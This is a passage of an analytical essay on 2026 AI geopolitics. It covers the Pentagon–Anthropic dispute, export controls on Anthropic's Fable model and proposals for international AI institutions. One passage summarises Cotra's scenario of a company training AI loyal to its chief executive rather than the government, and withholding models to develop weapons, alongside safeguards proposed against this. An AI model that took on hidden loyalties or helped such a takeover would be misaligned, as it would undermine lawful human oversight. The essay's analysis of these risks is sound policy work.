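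The Pentagon got rid of a supplier whose terms it disliked, although a technopolar reading would have predicted that it would accept those terms because Claude was deep inside its classified systems. The military did depend on Claude, which it went on using for seven months after denouncing Anthropic, but that dependence didn't last. Anthropic kept its two limits, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. A statist reading would have predicted that Anthropic would give in, as Jack Ma did, or that the government would compel it. Lin's ruling protected the rest of Anthropic's business, although the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars.

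The statist reading is still somewhat stronger. Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not make rules for the American military, and sovereignty requires the power to make rules.

Anthropic was in a weaker position than Musk had been in Ukraine. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Anthropic also could not switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems, as Musk's staff could with a Starlink service in use. Anthropic's leverage lay in future versions of Claude, and the appeals judges took that seriously because an army can't use the same model forever. They accepted, in effect, Bremmer and Suleyman's point that whoever trains a model has power over whoever depends on it, and treated that power as a good reason for the government to remove the company.

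### The export controls of June 2026

During these lawsuits, Washington acted against Anthropic again, this time over foreign users. As Douthat tells it, the company had released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a customer, found a way around some of them. When the White House learned of this, officials judged Anthropic's response inadequate and used export controls to bar everyone outside the United States, and foreign nationals inside it, from using Fable. Anthropic took this as an order to shut the model down. The controls were temporary, and *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) gives 30 June as the end of the dispute.

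The administration showed that it could take Anthropic's model away, although Anthropic got it back. Anthropic complied with the order, as a statist reading would have predicted, whereas a technopolar reading would have predicted that it would defy the order or find a way around it. The episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few businesses would set AI's course whatever Washington did. Bremmer and Suleyman were right that governments write rules slowly, but a government can stop a product's sale without writing rules for it. Their case on knowledge is stronger, since Amazon found the flaw before any government agency did.

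Segal worries that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. When foreign customers lost access to a leading American model in June 2026, the US government had ordered it.

### Does company power provoke the state?

Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, sees government crackdowns as a sign of how powerful technology companies have become. His *Digital Disintegration* (2025) calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords" because they control things that everyone else needs. Nvidia supplies 92% of the specialised chips in data centres, and OpenAI decides through its licence terms who may use its best models. Weymouth argues that existing international institutions cannot restrain such companies because governments designed those institutions to discipline states. Governments therefore reassert control through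 export controls and bans on foreign platforms. When they can't manage alone, they form "techno-blocs", alliances with other governments that include the companies as partners.

This explains the Pentagon dispute well. Hegseth complained that a supplier wanted a veto over the military, and he would hardly have gone to such lengths over an unimportant supplier. It explains export controls less well. Washington restricted chip sales mainly to hold back China, and Douthat presumes that fear of Chinese access also motivated the Fable order. Rivalry between states would account for both measures even if the companies had no power of their own.

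The technopolar thesis also risks becoming impossible to refute if governments yielding to companies and governments cracking down on them both count as evidence that the companies are powerful. Checking whether the crackdowns work avoids this problem. Weymouth expects the companies to remain centres of power that governments cannot fully control, and so far the record is mixed. Washington removed Claude from the Pentagon and Fable from foreign markets, but it did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits.

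### Who are the poles?

Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%. Froman thinks these figures probably understate China's capacity, but other countries are far behind either way. But Segal also describes the companies as indispensable partners of states and as geopolitical actors in their own right, and he thinks Washington has yet to find a workable balance with them.

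His percentages are broken down by country, while those of Pilz and colleagues are broken down by owner. A Microsoft data centre in Virginia adds to the American share in his figures and to the private share in theirs. Neither set of figures shows who is in charge, because that depends on who can give the owners orders.

Douthat writes that if economies come to run on AI models made and regulated in America, "the US government will control the on-off switch". Fable supports him, and for a country that depends on American AI, this may matter most. But Washington could not switch off open-weight models, which Douthat concedes may stay competitive. He is also unsure how the struggle inside the United States will end. It could lead to nationalisation in all but name, or to something close to a corporate takeover of the government.

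Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the most important divide may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he points out that universities began the research behind systems like ChatGPT, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. He compares today's companies with the East India Company. He grants that they lack its army and its share of world trade, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

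Chesterman's explanation for weak regulation partly undercuts his argument, however. He says states outside Europe have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. If so, the companies are free partly because states compete with each other, and a government that came to fear a company more than a foreign rival might regulate it after all. Chesterman also notes that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies to strengthen their own power. The Fable order, which came after he wrote, suggests that an elected government can command them too.

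In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of advanced AI, describes the one future in which a company would clearly meet Waltz's condition and rival a great power. Cotra does not say any company can do this now. In June 2026 the leading companies were within a few months of one another and their products were fairly interchangeable, which is also why the Pentagon could replace Claude.

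Her scenario depends on AI becoming good enough at AI research to speed up its own development enormously. A lead of a few months would then turn into a vast gap in capability, and armies and police forces might have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend against that same AI. The company could train that AI to obey its chief executive instead of the government. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. The argument fails if progress speeds up only gradually or if rivals keep up.

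A reader of Cotra's essay replied that governments would more likely nationalise such a company, partly or fully, before it got that far. This is plausible, given how readily Washington threatened to commandeer one model and blocked another in 2026. But officials can only step in if they know what a company has built, and they might not know if it kept its best models to itself. Cotra therefore wants the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally. She would also have them train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training in a different loyalty. A third party would need to check that companies comply with both requirements.

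## The proposed rules for AI: five principles and three institutions

Cotra's safeguards are laws that a single country could pass. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted international institutions, because a dangerous model from the least regulated country can harm all the others. They called their approach technoprudentialism, which Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines as finding and reducing risks to global stability from technologies such as AI before they occur, without choking off innovation.

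The name adapts "macroprudential", a term from financial regulation. Macroprudential supervisors check whether the financial system as a whole is sound, not just each bank, because banks that look safe individually can fail together if they all hold the same bad mortgages. Bremmer and Suleyman model their approach on the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which watch for such risks across borders.

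Eurasia Group says macroprudential bodies work largely "above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises financial stability as a vital public good, and it expects technoprudential bodies to do the same. The comparison is weakest here, because almost no government gains from a global banking crisis, while Washington and Beijing each expect to gain from a lead in AI.

They also wrote that governments would have to start "from scratch". A letter to Foreign Affairs, "An AI Oversight" (2023), objected that they had ignored a decade of policy work. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same complaint to them in person in September 2023, at a discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. He cited work at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer replied that he knew of this work but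 national leaders had not treated it as a priority until that year. That is probably true, but it is no reason to discard what their officials had already written. Suleyman told the same audience that existing regulation could achieve a lot, which is hard to reconcile with starting from scratch.

### What the principles demand

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. They restated these principles for policymakers in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023).

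Precaution means preventing harm rather than repairing it, since some harm might be irreversible. Developers would have to prove that a system is safe above "some reasonable threshold", much as drug companies have to run trials before selling a drug. Suleyman suggested at the Council on Foreign Relations that the standard might even be "provable safety", though he said he held the idea lightly and called it very un-American.

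But nobody knows how to supply the proof. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the same panel, pointed out that engineers have techniques for making sure an autopilot behaves as expected, but that these do not work on the deep learning systems behind today's AI. Three years later Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that scientists still could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. A strict threshold would therefore effectively ban new frontier models, while a lax one would add paperwork but do little else. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say how strict the threshold should be.

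The United States has taken the opposite approach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Agile governance means writing rules that officials can revise as AI changes, because a rule written today may be irrelevant in a few months. But officials can loosen such rules as quickly as they tighten them. In 2026 the European Union revised its AI Act before all of it had taken effect, and delayed the obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months.

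Targeted governance means using different tools for different risks. Regulators might control the sale of advanced chips but offer only voluntary guidance where the risk is low. To choose well, they would need to understand the technology and have direct access to the most important models. Governments have made some progress here. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

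"Impermeable" is the most demanding of the five principles. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because a single defector could release a model that does enormous damage. They want a system of rules that covers every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users, and that is easy to join and hard to leave. They also say states should always keep a final veto over policy, but they do not explain whether each state would have its own veto or whether states could only outvote companies as a group. If each state has one, any of them can block rules meant to cover every country.

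Countries are instead sorting themselves into rival groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China and tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership of 24 signatories to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, but the Dialogue was a forum for discussion and made no rules.

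The principle may also require more than is necessary. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so rules covering only those two countries would probably reach most developers capable of training a frontier model. Other countries might catch up later, but the delay would give everyone time to prepare.

### Seats for companies

The principle of inclusion depends most directly on the technopolar thesis. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that companies control AI, so any agreement that leaves them out will fail. They want companies to attend international summits and sign agreements, alongside scientists, trade unions and civil society groups. Companies would not have the same rights as states, and governments would decide some matters alone.

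Giving AI companies a seat in rule-making invites regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to constrain them. Suleyman ran an AI company when he co-wrote the proposal, so he was asking for a seat for his own industry. He and Bremmer acknowledge the danger and say governments must guard against it, but they don't say how. They also argue that keeping companies out has worked badly, while a company that signs an agreement is at least bound by it. In their account, governments let the older technology companies do as they liked, the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly, which helped neither the companies nor the public.

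Bremmer was more candid when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments governing together, and implied that he would not propose it if there were ten years to get the rules right. Urgency is a reason to accept the risk of capture, but it does not reduce that risk. The states' veto does not help much either. A government can veto a bad rule, but captured regulators usually write weak rules or none, which leaves nothing to veto.

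Companies got their seats in June 2026, when France invited AI executives to a working lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in Évian. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat next to French president Emmanuel Macron. Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that leaders had already held a formal meeting with internet executives at the Deauville summit in 2011.

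Axios also reports that Altman, behind closed doors, urged the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine" and said that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law. These remarks do not sound like those of a head of state, who would hardly describe their own country as subject to another's laws.

After the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that governments and companies were coming together around the idea of a forum for AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The United States would lead the forum, and its members would be democracies. Including the companies would satisfy one of Bremmer and Suleyman's principles, but leaving out China would violate another.

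The UN's telecommunications agency has gone further in giving executives a formal role. In July 2026 it helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. But Tanner and colleagues report that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, not rules for frontier models.

Companies have come closest to signing an agreement of the kind Bremmer and Suleyman wanted in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.)

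One criticism of the Accord is that it makes self-regulation state policy. A voluntary commitment does not bind a company that changes its mind. The Accord also falls short of Bremmer and Suleyman's own standard. In 2023 they welcomed an earlier set of voluntary pledges, which Suleyman's company had signed, but called them no substitute for binding national and international regulation.

### A scientific panel

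Bremmer and Suleyman want at least three institutions, which would divide the work between them. Suppose, for example, that someone uploads an open-weight model that gives real help in making a dangerous pathogen.

A global scientific panel would have regularly assessed what AI can do before the upload, including how much models help people without training in biology, so that governments would already agree on the danger. It could not stop anyone from uploading anything. The panel would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Bremmer credits the IPCC with getting 193 countries to agree on how much the planet has warmed, and thinks countries are much more likely to regulate well once they agree on the problem.

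However, the IPCC's sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023. On that schedule, the AI panel's findings on pathogens would describe models that had been out of use for years, which would fall short of the principle of agility. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so it is less independent of them than Bremmer and Suleyman want the AI panel to be.

Of the three institutions, only this one now exists. Bremmer served on the UN advisory body that recommended it in 2024, and the General Assembly established it the following year as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company (UN, 2026). They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plan a comprehensive one for 2027, with shorter briefs on specific topics in between. Reporting annually addresses much of the objection about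 speed, although AI can still change a lot in a year.

The preliminary report warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. That is an argument for precaution, but the UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted the panel to consider technical policy solutions as well. In the pathogen case, the panel could tell governments that open-weight models had become dangerous, but not whether to restrict them.

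Even if people agree on the science, they may not agree on priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

### Arms control for chips and data centres

Bremmer and Suleyman call the relationship between the United States and China the most important in AI. They want the two countries to accept limits that a third party would propose and police, with inspections modelled on those used in arms control. Inspectors would monitor advanced chips and data centres, which are much harder to hide than software. The two governments would also jointly build safety constraints, such as limits on instructions for making pathogens, into open-weight models.

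How much this would help depends on where the uploaded model came from. If a developer had trained it from scratch in a large data centre, inspectors could have noticed the training run and asked about safeguards. But someone who downloaded an existing model and stripped out its safeguards would have needed few chips and no data centre, so inspectors would have seen nothing. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that governments can do little to stop models from spreading after training.

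Talks between the United States and China have gone better than Bremmer expected at the start of 2026, when he said in a GZERO Media clip from the Munich Security Conference that there was "literally zero trust" between them on AI. The two governments held an AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also scheduled a further "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

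Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. As Bessent describes it, this understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

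Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding includes inspections or a third party to carry them out. The United States restricts China's access to chips instead of regulating them jointly with China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, the zero-sum view that Bremmer and Suleyman hoped arms control would soften.

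### A board that can take models down

Bremmer and Suleyman's third institution, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would take over once the model is online. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, a body of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators that the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The new board would pool expertise, watch for AI risks and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to the banks whose failure could bring down the financial system.

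Bremmer and Suleyman want the board to have "clear authority" to take down extremely dangerous open-weight models that people upload, or to direct national authorities to do so. They accept that this means some online censorship.

In the pathogen case, the board would order the website hosting the model to remove it. If the website's owner already worked with the board, this might take an hour, and it would stop most casual users from finding the model. It would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, or copies on servers in countries that ignored the board. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that Washington and Beijing could also use "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation, which presumably means breaking into other people's computers to disable the copies. A government might well regard that as an attack if the computers were in its territory.

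The Financial Stability Board has no comparable power. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its members carry out its recommendations voluntarily, through their own laws. Every year, for example, it publishes a list of the banks that matter most to the global system, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital. This works reasonably well because governments want their own banks to be sound. Bremmer and Suleyman use the board as a model but add the power to command unwilling governments. States could grant that power by treaty, but the board's success is no evidence that they would.

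They would also have to agree on which models count as extremely dangerous. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the board would often order Chinese companies to take models down. Beijing could suspect Washington of using the board to remove competitors, and Washington could suspect Beijing of protecting its own companies. The board could avoid this dispute only if it really were independent of geopolitics.

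Tanner and colleagues describe more than half a dozen international AI meetings and initiatives from the summer of 2026, none of which created a body that can order anyone to take down a model. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing comes closest to what the board would do in a crisis, but it connects only two governments and gives neither authority over the other.

In June 2026 Bremmer was still describing technology companies as "functional sovereigns" in their own ecosystems, and he called the state of AI governance "not sustainable", according to GZERO Media's *AI governance at a crossroads*. In August he examined why almost nobody was governing AI in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, 2026). He gave his latest assessment on 28 September, two days after the United States and China announced their incident channel. In the video *The world isn't governing AI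 fast enough* (Bremmer, 2026), he said the two countries still appeared to be heading toward confrontation over AI instead of cooperation.
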